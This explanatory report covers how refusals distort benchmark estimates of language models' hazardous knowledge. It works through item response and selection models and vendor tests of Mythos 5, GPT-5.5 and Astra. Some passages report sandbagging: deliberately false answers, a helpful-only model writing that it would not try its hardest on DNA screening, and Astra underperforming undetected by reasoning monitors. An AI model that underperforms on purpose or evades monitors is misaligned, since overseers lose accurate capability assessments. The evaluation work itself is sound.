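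An item that shows DIF isn't necessarily faulty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 school test items and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test covered by design. Experts should review a flagged pair before the evaluator drops it.

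## Can a statistical model separate knowledge from willingness to answer?

A statistical model can partly separate knowledge from willingness to answer, but not from one language model's refusals alone. It also requires either responses from other language models to the same items or a change of wording that affects willingness but not knowledge. Item response theory applies to the first case. It explains each response by a trait of the test-taker, usually ability, and properties of the item. Researchers who study skipped questions in human exams add willingness to answer as a second trait. The second case calls for a method that economists developed to handle missing wage data.

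### An equation for knowledge

The Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory, gives the probability that a language model gets an item right:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

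These units have no natural zero because, as Land and Bikel explain, adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. They therefore pull the average ability towards 0 and the standard deviation of the abilities towards 1. An ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models in that study, so the number would change with a different set of models.

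Dhar and colleagues fitted the Rasch model and two extensions to their benchmark data. The fuller extension adds a, which measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, and c, the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

On a four-option item, the guessing parameter c is around 0.25, so a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The plain Rasch form suits open questions, where guesses rarely succeed.

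The Rasch model already helps with refusals, because it can use other models' answers to estimate how hard the refused items are. Suppose a language model gets 80% right on items of difficulty 0, which puts its ability at about 1.4. It refuses ten harder items, which have an estimated difficulty of 1.4. Its predicted chance of getting each one right is 50%, so it would probably get 5 of the ten right rather than the 8 suggested by its accuracy on the items it answered.

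This works only if a single ability accounts for performance on the whole test. Luo and colleagues compared two models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug. Their totals differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug was better at a type of logic puzzle. A developer who removed virology from a model's training data could create a much wider gap between subjects, and the estimate of 5 out of 10 would then be far too high.

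### An equation for answering

Another equation gives the probability that the model answers at all:

P(answer) = σ(ξ − γ − δw)

| Symbol | Property of | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Language model | Ability |
| b | Item | Difficulty |
| ξ | Language model | General willingness to answer |
| γ | Item | Sensitivity, or how strongly the item invites a refusal |
| w | Wording | 1 for misuse framing, 0 for neutral wording |
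| δ | Misuse framing | How far the framing lowers willingness |

If ξ − γ is 2.2 and δ is also 2.2, the model answers 90% of the time in neutral wording and 50% under misuse framing. The same δ has a smaller effect near the ends of the scale, where it would lower an answer rate of 99% to 92%, or one of 10% to 1%. An evaluator should estimate δ separately for each language model, because one value is unlikely to suit them all. In Kanke's experiment, mentioning a political campaign greatly raised GPT-5.5's refusals but not Grok's.

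Together, the equations give the probability of every outcome. Suppose P(correct) is 80% for all items:

| Outcome | Probability | Neutral wording | Misuse framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | P(answer) × P(correct) | 72% | 40% |
| Wrong | P(answer) × (1 − P(correct)) | 18% | 10% |
| Refused | 1 − P(answer) | 10% | 50% |

To fit the equations, software searches for the values of θ, b, ξ, γ and δ that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A refusal enters only through the answering equation, so it lowers the estimate of the model's willingness to answer but does not count as a wrong answer.

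### Why the correlation between ability and willingness matters

Refusals can still be evidence about ability if ability (θ) and willingness to answer (ξ) are correlated. Suppose both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the language models in a study, with correlation r. Before looking at any answers, the best guess for the ability of a model with willingness ξ is r × ξ. For a very cautious model with ξ = −2, that guess is −1 if r is 0.5, and +1 if r is −0.5. A negative correlation is plausible, since the companies with the strongest models may also run the strictest filters.

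The guess matters less as the model answers more items. For a model like Kimi K2.6, which answered only about 5% of the RefusalBench prompts, the guess could make up most of the estimate. If r is 0, the evaluator can't infer anything about a model's ability from its willingness to answer.

This correlation is across a group of language models, so an evaluator with only one model, and therefore one θ and one ξ, cannot estimate it. Instead, a link between the items' sensitivity and their difficulty distorts a single model's score. If the most sensitive items are also the hardest, accuracy among answered items is too high, however willing the model is to answer in general.

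### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. When a dropped connection loses a reply, the loss doesn't depend on the item or on what the model would have said. Such replies are missing completely at random, so the evaluator can leave them out without biasing the results, though the estimates will be somewhat less precise.

Answers are, confusingly, called "missing at random" when their absence depends only on things the evaluator can see. Suppose a test has 60 physics items and 40 biology items, and a filter blocks half of the biology items regardless of difficulty. The model gets 54 of the physics items right (90%) and 10 of the 20 biology items that reach it (50%). Its accuracy among answered items is 64 out of 80, or 80%. That is too high, because biology makes up 40% of the test but only a quarter of the answers. Applying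 the 50% to all 40 biology items gives a fair estimate of 74 right out of 100.

Now suppose the filter blocks the 20 most specialised biology items, and the model would have got only 4 of them right. The true total is 68, but the same correction gives 74. These answers are "missing not at random" because, even among biology items, whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been.

According to *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, a missing answer can depend on the answer itself, on the test-taker's general tendency to respond, or on both. The answering equation accounts for the general tendency, but not for a model that abstains on exactly the items it would get wrong, because whether that model answers an item gives information about correctness that θ, b, ξ and γ do not capture.

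Answers lost to safety refusals are seldom missing at random, because the technical detail that makes an item look dangerous often also makes it hard. Controlling for subject usually doesn't remove this link between refusal and difficulty, because subject labels are too coarse. WMDP may be an exception. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that in several WMDP domains, multiple-choice accuracy was at least as high on the usually refused items as on the rest.

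The link between knowledge and willingness to answer can also vary within one test. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analysed a questionnaire with sections on mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. Whether people responded to the mathematics items depended significantly on their ability, so the paper describes penalising blanks there as reasonable. In the other sections the dependence was weak. Ignoring the blanks changed which ability groups people were assigned to and made the estimates of item difficulty less stable. A benchmark that mixes chemistry with computer security may also need to treat refusals separately for each subject.

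### A framework that classifies refusals in two ways

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) describe a fast way to fit item response models to large sets of benchmark results, such as those of 2,211 language models on 12,032 items. Their method uses only the recorded answers and does not model the missing ones. They tested whether missing answers harm its results by running simulations, usually with 1,000 artificial models and 1,000 items.

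In one simulation, Qu and colleagues delete up to 80% of the answers completely at random. They list safety refusals among the real-world causes of such missing answers, along with slow connections and rate limits, because they regard all of these as external failures. But external failures aren't necessarily random. A filter triggered by virology will block virology items every time, no matter which company runs it.

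The same appendix gives safety mechanisms as one reason answers can be missing not at random. To imitate this, Qu and colleagues picked some items at random and deleted every wrong answer to them. If six models got such an item right and four got it wrong, only the six right answers remained, which made the item look as if any model would get it right. Their method still ranked the models and items well.

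That result is reassuring about abstention by models that can detect their likely errors, but it is less informative about safety refusals, which also remove right answers. The simulated models also don't differ in willingness to answer, because the deletions depend only on the item and on whether the answer was wrong. A more realistic simulation would give each model its own ξ, correlate it with θ, and delete both right and wrong answers.

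### Earlier work on people who skip questions

Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, proposed a way to judge how far an analyst can ignore missing answers and to correct the estimates when ignoring them is unsafe. They tested it in simulations and on data from a medical disability scale. The answering equation comes from this line of work, which refers to a tendency to respond rather than willingness.

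Analysts of school surveys must choose whether to count blanks as wrong or leave them out. *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)* (Rose, von Davier and Xu, 2010) compared both rules with two model-based alternatives, using simulations and results from about 250,000 students in 30 OECD countries. One adds a trait, much like ξ, estimated from which items each student answered. The other groups students within each country by how much they left out and treats each group as a separate population. An evaluator could likewise group language models by refusal rate, which would avoid assuming that ability rises or falls steadily with willingness.

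In simulations by Glas and Pimentel (2006, *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*), treating missing answers as harmless significantly increased estimation errors, and adding an equation for the missing answers largely solved the problem. *Nonignorable data in IRT models*, by Glas, Pimentel and Lamers, added covariates, which are recorded facts that help predict whether someone responds. The term δw similarly uses prompt wording to help predict whether an AI model answers.

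Psychologists also use response trees, which split one outcome into a series of decisions with an equation for each. The knowledge and answering equations make a tree with two branches. A provider filter adds a third, so that the probability of a right answer on record becomes:

P(filter lets the item through) × P(model answers) × P(correct)

On BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% and the model itself refused another 4%. A statistical model with a single willingness trait would combine these into one rate of 44%. Using separate branches for filter blocks and refusals keeps the two rates distinct, which matters if the company later changes the filter but not GPT-5.5 itself.

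### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman faced a similar problem in 1979 while studying labour supply. Researchers see wages only for people who have jobs. If people who would earn little are more likely to stay out of work, the average wage of workers is higher than what people overall could earn on average.

Heckman's model has a selection equation, for whether a value appears in the data, and an outcome equation, for the value itself. Each equation has an error term for the influences it leaves out, and ρ is the correlation between the two error terms. As *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011) explains, there is no selection bias if ρ is 0. For a language model, selection is whether it answers, and the outcome is whether the answer is right. The method suits an evaluator with a single language model, because ρ can describe how the two error terms are related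 across items.

Heckman's original two-step calculation assumes an outcome on a continuous scale, such as a wage. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) notes that Heckman's correction does not simply carry over to other kinds of outcome. For right-or-wrong answers, an evaluator can use a bivariate probit, which fits two equations with yes-or-no outcomes together.

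The method also needs a variable that affects whether an answer is missing but has no direct effect on the answer, according to *Quality control, data cleaning, imputation* (2021). Statisticians call this condition an exclusion restriction. Survey researchers have to find such a variable in the data they have collected. An evaluator of language models can create one by rewording the questions, provided that misuse framing changes the model's willingness to answer and both versions require the same knowledge.

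Some prompt changes break the restriction. The medical benchmark *JMed48k* includes 2,579 items with images and also tests models on those items with the images removed. Without the images, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes returned an empty answer and a note that the figure was missing. Removing an image therefore affects whether a model answers, but it also removes information the model needs to answer correctly.

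*On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) warns that an invalid exclusion restriction makes the results unreliable. Even with a valid restriction, the method assumes that the error terms follow a particular joint distribution, usually the normal. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) calls such assumptions strong.

That paper proposes a different kind of helper variable for cases such as customers who leave no rating. A language model estimates the rating from the customer's chat transcript. The estimate may be biased, but among customers with the same true rating and other recorded facts, it must be unrelated to whether they left a rating. A model's multiple-choice answers might serve the same purpose for open questions it refuses, though nobody appears to have tested this.

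### An example with 100 items

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 open questions in neutral wording and gets 72 right. Under misuse framing it answers 50 of those 90 and gets 45 right.

| Items | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in both wordings | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Refused only under misuse framing | 40 | 27 in neutral wording | 67.5% |
| Refused in both wordings | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |

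Accuracy among answered items rises from 80% (72 out of 90) to 90% (45 out of 50) with no gain in knowledge. If sensitivity were unrelated to difficulty, accuracy would have stayed at 80%, or about 40 of the 50, as in the table of outcomes. The five extra correct answers indicate that sensitivity and difficulty are related.

The neutral results alone cannot show what the model knows about the last 10 items. In a bivariate probit, they are consistent with any value of ρ. Accuracy on the whole test would be 80% if ρ is 0, 72% if it is 1, and 82% if it is −1. The last two figures are the worst-case bounds, so the method has not yet narrowed the range.

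The misuse results narrow this down. Let Φ₂(t, k; ρ) be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below t and k. The model answers when the variable for sensitivity is below t, and it is right when the variable for difficulty is below k. An answer rate of 90% puts t at 1.28, and a rate of 50% puts it at 0. The shares of items answered correctly then give:

Φ₂(1.28, k; ρ) = 0.72

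Φ₂(0, k; ρ) = 0.45

The solution is k ≈ 0.70 and ρ ≈ 0.56. A k of 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of about 76% on the whole test. Accuracy falls from 90% on the least sensitive half of the test to 67.5% on the next 40 items. If the decline follows the normal curve, the model would get about 37% of the last 10 items right, or roughly 4.

The Refusal Index in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* also relies on a joint normal distribution, but the evaluator never has to make the model answer questions it refused.

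The estimate of 76% depends on three assumptions. First, the misuse framing must not change any answer the model gives, so the 45 items it got right under that framing must also have been right in neutral wording. The evaluator can check this with the matched pairs. Second, the model must not answer any item under misuse framing that it refused in neutral wording. Third, its refusals must be consistent from run to run. If they varied by chance, the evaluator would have to repeat each version and estimate refusal rates.

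The normal distribution is the hardest assumption to defend. If the last 10 items resembled the 40 before them, the model would get about 7 right, for an accuracy of 79%. We cannot tell from these results whether 76% or 79% is right, because the calculation uses four observed percentages to find four unknowns (two values of t, one of k and one of ρ) and so fits them perfectly. A third wording would provide a check. If a milder framing made the model answer 75 items, the fitted curve predicts about 63 right, and a very different count would be evidence against the curve.

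The sample is also small. For 27 right out of 40, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 80%. The estimate for the last 10 items depends on that figure, so it is even less certain.

### Items that nobody answers

If every language model refuses an item, the evaluator cannot estimate its difficulty from the data. Any value of b fits equally well, and the estimate of γ grows without limit. The evaluator can only drop the item or guess its difficulty from similar ones. On WMDP-style tests, dropping such items could remove the most hazardous ones, which safety researchers most want to know about.

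Items with identical results cause a milder version of the problem. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items (8%) because every generative model had given the same answer, and many of these came from safety tests. In Qu and colleagues' comparison, the widely used program mirt failed to produce estimates for four of six large benchmarks, including GPQA. They blame data like this, including items with nearly constant results.

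Rewording cannot help with a model that refuses nearly everything in neutral wording either, because the framing has almost no answers left to remove.

### Too few language models

Estimating an item's difficulty takes many test-takers. Qu and colleagues found in simulations that adding items improved their estimates of the models' abilities but did little to improve their estimates of the items. Adding models did improve the item estimates. Their smallest simulation had 200 models. The refusal studies in biology had far fewer, with 19 models in RefusalBench and 16 configurations in BioSecBench-Refusal.

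The standard error of b is roughly 1/√(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of models that answer the item and p is the share of those that get it right. With 16 models and half of them right, the standard error is 0.5. If a model's estimated chance of answering the item correctly is 50%, the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 27% to 73%. If half of the 16 models refuse the item, the interval widens to about 20% to 80%.

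The correlation between ability (θ) and willingness to answer (ξ) is no easier to estimate. Even if each model's ability and willingness were known exactly, an estimate of −0.5 from 16 independent models would have a 95% interval from about −0.8 to almost 0. With so few models, an evaluator could hardly tell a strong correlation from none.

### Shared filters

Multiplying the probabilities of separate outcomes is valid only if the outcomes are independent once the traits and item properties are known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that independence can fail even for models with no memory from one item to the next, because two items may share some further factor.

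A provider filter is such a factor. If one rule blocks all 40 virology items in a test, the answering equation treats this as 40 separate decisions, and the estimate of ξ looks far more precise than it is. The filter may also block no chemistry items, in which case a single willingness estimate for the whole test describes neither subject. Estimating willingness separately for each subject would help, as would adding a separate branch for the filter.

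Filters also make language models less independent of each other, because models from the same company share a filter. BioSecBench-Refusal tested 16 configurations, but for estimating how a filter affects refusals, they are closer to four test-takers, one per company. To avoid near-duplicates, Land and Bikel left out any model whose pattern of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another's. A similar check on refusals would probably remove many models from the same company.

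*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists independence among the conditions for comparing abilities across groups. The items must also measure as many traits as the equations assume and work the same way for every group of test-takers. If one company's filter reacts to protein names and another's to the type of task, the evaluator needs a separate value of γ for each company.

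### Deliberate errors

All of these methods assume that a wrong answer reflects a lack of knowledge. A model that gives false answers on purpose will appear to have lower ability (θ), or the items will appear to have higher difficulty (b).

In the 100-item example, suppose that under misuse framing the model deliberately gives false answers to 10 of the 45 items it would otherwise get right. It still answers 50 items, but only 35 correctly, or 70%. The neutral total is still 72, so subtracting 35 would leave 37 right answers for the 40 newly refused items, or 92.5%. This makes the sensitive items look easier than the rest. The bivariate probit would then estimate accuracy on the whole test at about 82% instead of 76%, implying that the model knows nearly all of the last 10 items.

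An evaluator who compares the pairs would see 10 items go from right to wrong and know that the framing had changed the answers. But if the model gives the same false answers under both wordings, the pairs match and the errors look like ordinary ignorance.

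## How is knowledge measured when the released model refuses?

Developers often test a version of the model that refuses less than the one they release. Outside evaluators can rarely get such a version, so they use question formats that lead to few refusals, harmless questions on related subjects, or a model that hasn't yet been trained to refuse. Each of these methods avoids some refusals but introduces its own error.

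| What the evaluator tests | What it isolates | Who can use it | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version trained not to refuse | Knowledge, with most refusals gone | The developer and testers it chooses | The different training may have changed the model's ability |
| The released model with fewer filters | The model's knowledge and its own refusals, without provider blocks | Vetted partners | The model may still refuse |
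| Multiple-choice questions | Whether the model recognises the right answer | Anyone whose prompts get past the filter | Guessing raises scores, and the model may be unable to produce the answer itself |
| Harmless proxy questions | Neighbouring knowledge | Anyone, with the same proviso | The dangerous knowledge may differ from the proxy |
| A base model | Knowledge before refusal training | Anyone, if the weights are public | Base models follow instructions poorly and lack later training |

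### Three versions of one Claude model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a difference between their scores should come from the filters. Anthropic lifts those filters only in a vetted partner's own field. Cyber defenders get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. A small number of biology researchers were to get the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones. Neither group could expect to run all of WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, without some blocks.

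Anthropic also used a third version internally, called "helpful-only", which it had trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Mythos 5 doesn't have Fable 5's provider blocks but keeps the model's own refusals. The helpful-only version removes most of those refusals, but the training also changed the model's weights.

The coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives a direct comparison of the two released versions. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Claude Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If the two do equally well on the trials that no filter interrupts, the gap between them is:

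Mythos score − Fable score = q × (m − o)

Here q is the share of trials handed over, m is the score Mythos 5 would have got on those trials, and o is the score Opus 4.8 got after taking over. Dividing the 3.7-point gap by a q of 0.209 gives an m − o of about 18 points, yet Opus 4.8 was only 5.3 points behind Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark. Taking over halfway through a task may have lowered its score, or it may have been especially weak on the blocked tasks. Some of the gap could also be chance, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks.

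The comparison is not useful where the filters block nearly every attempt. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, they flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts. Anthropic therefore reports only Mythos 5's results for cybersecurity.

It also gives no Fable 5 scores for its main biology and chemistry tests, so outsiders have to rely on comparisons like the GPQA Diamond one, where both the testers and the filters differ.

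### Which version took which test

Anthropic found that refusals would lower the final Mythos 5 model's scores on some of the tests closest to known biological weapons, so it ran those tests on the helpful-only version. It used the final model for tests that were unlikely to cause refusals.

| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Helpful-only | 0.77 and 0.91, where Anthropic treats more than 0.80 as notable |
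| Virology Capabilities Test | Helpful-only | 0.56, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| DNA synthesis screening | Helpful-only | Succeeded on 2 of 10 targets, below the lower level of concern |
| Expert probing and trials with volunteers, in biology and chemistry | Helpful-only | Ratings by experts, no single score |
| RNA design and prediction | Final Mythos 5 | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people on design and the 90th on prediction |
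| Predicting whether a gene-therapy virus shell assembles | Final Mythos 5 | Highest median of the models tested |
| Organic chemistry | Final Mythos 5 | 90.1%, against 86.2% for Opus 4.8 |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Final Mythos 5 | 66.7%, against 59.6% for Opus 4.8 |

The two halves of the table describe different models, so an evaluator can't combine them into one profile of Mythos 5. Even within the helpful-only rows, a low score can have several causes. On the first virology task, the helpful-only model scored 0.77, below the 0.81 of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic attributes this to shorter answers that skip small steps the marking scheme rewards, rather than a real loss of ability. That is plausible, but a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was brevity, reluctance or ignorance.

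The evidence on weapons chemistry comes from people rather than automatic scoring. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three used only the internet. Participants rated the model's help as moderate overall. The control group was very small, and the helpfulness ratings reflect the chemists' skill as well as the model's advice.

### Did the helpful-only version hold back?

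The helpful-only version was also an earlier snapshot of the model, saved before training had finished. Anthropic expected its dangerous abilities to be about the same as the final model's but did not compare the two directly. A difference between their scores could have three parts:

helpful-only score − final score = effect of refusals + effect of the different training on ability + effect of the earlier snapshot

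Training a model to comply could make it more careless, change how long its answers are, or improve an ability that safety training had weakened. A single score can't separate these effects, but testing both versions on harmless questions would help. Suppose neither version refuses any of 500 ordinary chemistry questions, and the helpful-only version gets 82% right and the final one 85%. Refusals can't explain the 3-point gap, so it reflects a difference in ability or style. If the gap is the same on hazardous questions, the helpful-only version's score understates the final model's knowledge there by about 3 points.

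Anthropic checked whether the helpful-only version was still reluctant. Mythos Preview graded 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusing or holding back, including 1,700 from the helpful-only version's biology tests. Researchers then read the nine transcripts that scored above a set level. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but went ahead. In two, it wrote that it did not intend to try its hardest to defeat DNA screening. The ninth was unrelated to refusals.

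Two transcripts out of 1,700 are too few to change the overall results much, but both came from the same test and could have affected its result more. Anthropic argues that the hesitation did not noticeably worsen the work, and that the company's most important biology evidence came from harmless tasks. The review could catch reluctance only if it showed in the transcript and another Claude model recognised it.

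### What refusal training leaves alone

A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. If refusal training changed only a model's willingness to answer, the base model would be an ideal stand-in for the released one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared small open base models with their finished versions to see what the later training had changed.

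The researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model processed the false statement, they replaced one piece of its internal state with the matching piece from the true one, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and word to map where the fact influenced the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from the base and finished models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The researchers set weak effects to zero before comparing the maps, which may make the maps look more similar than they are.

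Pieces taken from the base model almost always worked in the finished one, but the reverse often failed. The later training apparently kept the old ways of representing facts and added new ones, so a base model could lack knowledge the finished model has.

Refusal changed much more. The base Llama model refused 21% of 100 harmful prompts and the finished one 98%, judging by phrases at the start of each reply. The two models' refusal directions also had little in common. Adding the finished model's direction to its internal state made it refuse all 100 harmless prompts, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. But adding the base model's direction to a version from partway through the later training made that version refuse 85% of harmless prompts, so the change was less complete than the result on the finished model suggests.

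These results support using a version of the model without refusal training as a rough guide to what the finished model knows. They don't show that the two will get the same score, because two models can store facts in the same places and still differ in how many they get right. The experiments on knowledge also used only simple statements, about topics such as cities, number sizes and translations, and models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

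Base models are also harder to test because they may respond to a plain question with more questions instead of an answer. Du and colleagues gave four worked examples before each statement. An evaluator who leaves out such examples could easily mistake a formatting failure for ignorance. Even the base model had a refusal rate of 21%.

### Harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks

Like WMDP, Anthropic's virus-shell test is a proxy, but it measures a skill rather than knowledge of facts. The model predicts which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the shells, had never published their sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic chose the task because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Correct assembly is the simplest trait of the shell to predict, and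 Anthropic calls success on the test necessary but not sufficient for harder design work. A low score would therefore be more informative about danger than a high one.

Another proxy was an exercise in protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them experts in plant disease and three generalists, each teamed up with a language-model specialist and used Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Two of the generalist teams beat all three expert teams, which Anthropic calls its strongest single sign that the model can replace rare expertise. The sign is weak because, with only six teams, a random finishing order would put at least two generalist teams ahead of every expert team one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the exercise also can't show how much the model contributed.

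A proxy test measures the released model's knowledge only if the safeguards don't block its questions. When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 would often have answered the questions in a harmless biology proxy instead, so the score would have measured Opus 4.8's knowledge.

### Testing GPT-5.5 with the filter off

OpenAI gave SecureBio something much like vetted access. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filter off but the model's own refusals intact. SecureBio reports scores for the later version.

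GPT-5.5 rarely refused on two tests made up of questions. It refused none of the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and scored 52.0%, ahead of every expert who had taken it. On a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, it refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. The virology score isn't directly comparable with Mythos 5's 0.56, because Anthropic ran its own version of the test on a model trained not to refuse.

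Refusals affected comparisons with older models. On World Class Bio, a test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2% on the rest. Counting GPT-5.4's refusals as wrong would lower its score to about 48%, behind GPT-5.5. To match GPT-5.5's 53.2% on the whole test, GPT-5.4 would have to score about 32% on the questions it refused. It may well be able to, but its refusals leave that untested. The problem is worse for Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90% of the pathogen test. It also refused more than half of a test on general laboratory methods, though it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered.

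Even with the filter turned off, GPT-5.5 often refused on a set of nine longer protein-design tasks with possible harmful uses. In one task, the model stated a refusal in every run but went on to describe a safer alternative that met many of the original criteria. Because runs with refusals could still earn points, its raw accuracy on several tasks was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. SecureBio also calculated a corrected accuracy that left out every run with a refusal statement. This discards evidence of knowledge from the excluded runs that earned points, while the raw accuracy counts withheld answers as failures.

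Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand. Two found it hard to establish how much the models knew about the biologists' own fields of virology because the models refused so many questions. Experts are best placed to recognise deep knowledge, but models are also most likely to refuse their questions.

### Which version does a published score describe?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar separation in safety tests. To check the model's own behaviour, OpenAI ran its main tests of responses to harmful requests without the system-level safeguards used in the released model, so the results don't measure how often users will be blocked. SecureBio had the same problem when it compared two earlier models. GPT-5.5 refused fewer risky prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's figure included the effect of a filter, so SecureBio drew no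 clear conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave after release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines dangerous capabilities for an unprotected model, as the levels at which it could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". An earlier version applied to Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists chemical and biological information among the risks it covers. Under the 2026 definition, a low score caused by a filter would not show that a model was below a dangerous level.

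Government testing can also measure a model without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities, and Anthropic states that the capability results in the cybersecurity chapter of its system card come from the model with safeguards off. The institute studied the strength of the safeguards separately. Those results don't measure capability, because a very capable model can still be hard to misuse through the released product.

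### Why outsiders can't repeat the tests

A chemist who wanted to check Anthropic's results would need the helpful-only version, the questions and the marking schemes. Anthropic gives unreleased versions only to testers it selects, and many of its life-science tests are private. There are good reasons for both restrictions. A model trained not to refuse would be useful to an attacker, and publishing the questions would let later models memorise the answers. But the restrictions mean readers have to trust Anthropic's choice of version, prompts and grader.

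Selected testers have limits too. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research and agreed with Anthropic's broad conclusion. Anthropic reports that METR also said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

The refusals an outside evaluator sees may also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of questions about pathogens from one account might be flagged. If that happened partway through the test, Astra would refuse later questions more often than earlier ones, whatever their content. Shuffling the questions would at least keep evaluators from mistaking that change for an effect of the subject.

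### Low WMDP scores after knowledge removal

After researchers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, a low WMDP score has at least three explanations. The training may have removed the knowledge, taught the model to withhold answers it still has, or left the knowledge in place but hard to reach through ordinary questions. The difference matters to anyone releasing a model's weights, because other people can then train the model further.

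Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | WMDP score | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Near 25% | Equally poor results in other formats and on tasks that rely on the same facts |
| Withheld | Anything from 0% upwards | Refusals in open form, or wrong answers where the model seems to avoid the right one |
| Hard to reach | Near 25% in the usual format | Better results in some wordings, formats or related tasks |

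A score well below 25% is suspicious, because a model can't reliably avoid right answers without some information about which they are. On WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, guessing would score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of tests, given a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75/408), or 2.1 percentage points, so a score of 15% would be far outside that range. Before concluding that the model still knows the answers, the evaluator should shuffle the options, since a model that always picks D would also score badly if D were seldom correct.

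A score near 25% fits all three explanations. WMDP's usual scoring uses only the answer letters, so training could disrupt the model's choice of letter without affecting its knowledge. If a model scores 26% that way but 60% when the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answers, the training has clearly not removed all of the knowledge.

Reading the model's reasoning may not expose withheld knowledge either. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, the systems that monitor its reasoning didn't detect it. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it does mean that reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance is weak evidence that a wrong answer is a real mistake.

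A researcher with access to the weights can look for knowledge without asking the model for an answer. Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a base model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones. On the finished Llama model, it did about as well as a classifier trained on that model itself, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 points across six sets of statements. If a similar classifier still worked on chemistry statements after forgetting training, some of the knowledge would presumably remain. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the training might have changed how the model represents facts without erasing them. Du and colleagues tested ordinary assistant training on everyday facts, so their result may not apply to forgetting training, which is meant to change knowledge that ordinary training seems to leave alone.

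Tests that give the model information about the subject need a control, because the model may learn the subject from that information. Suppose a model's score rises from 26% to 60% after it receives such information. If a similar model that was never trained on the subject rises from 26% to 55% with the same help, only the 5-point difference suggests that the first model had retained any knowledge of the subject.
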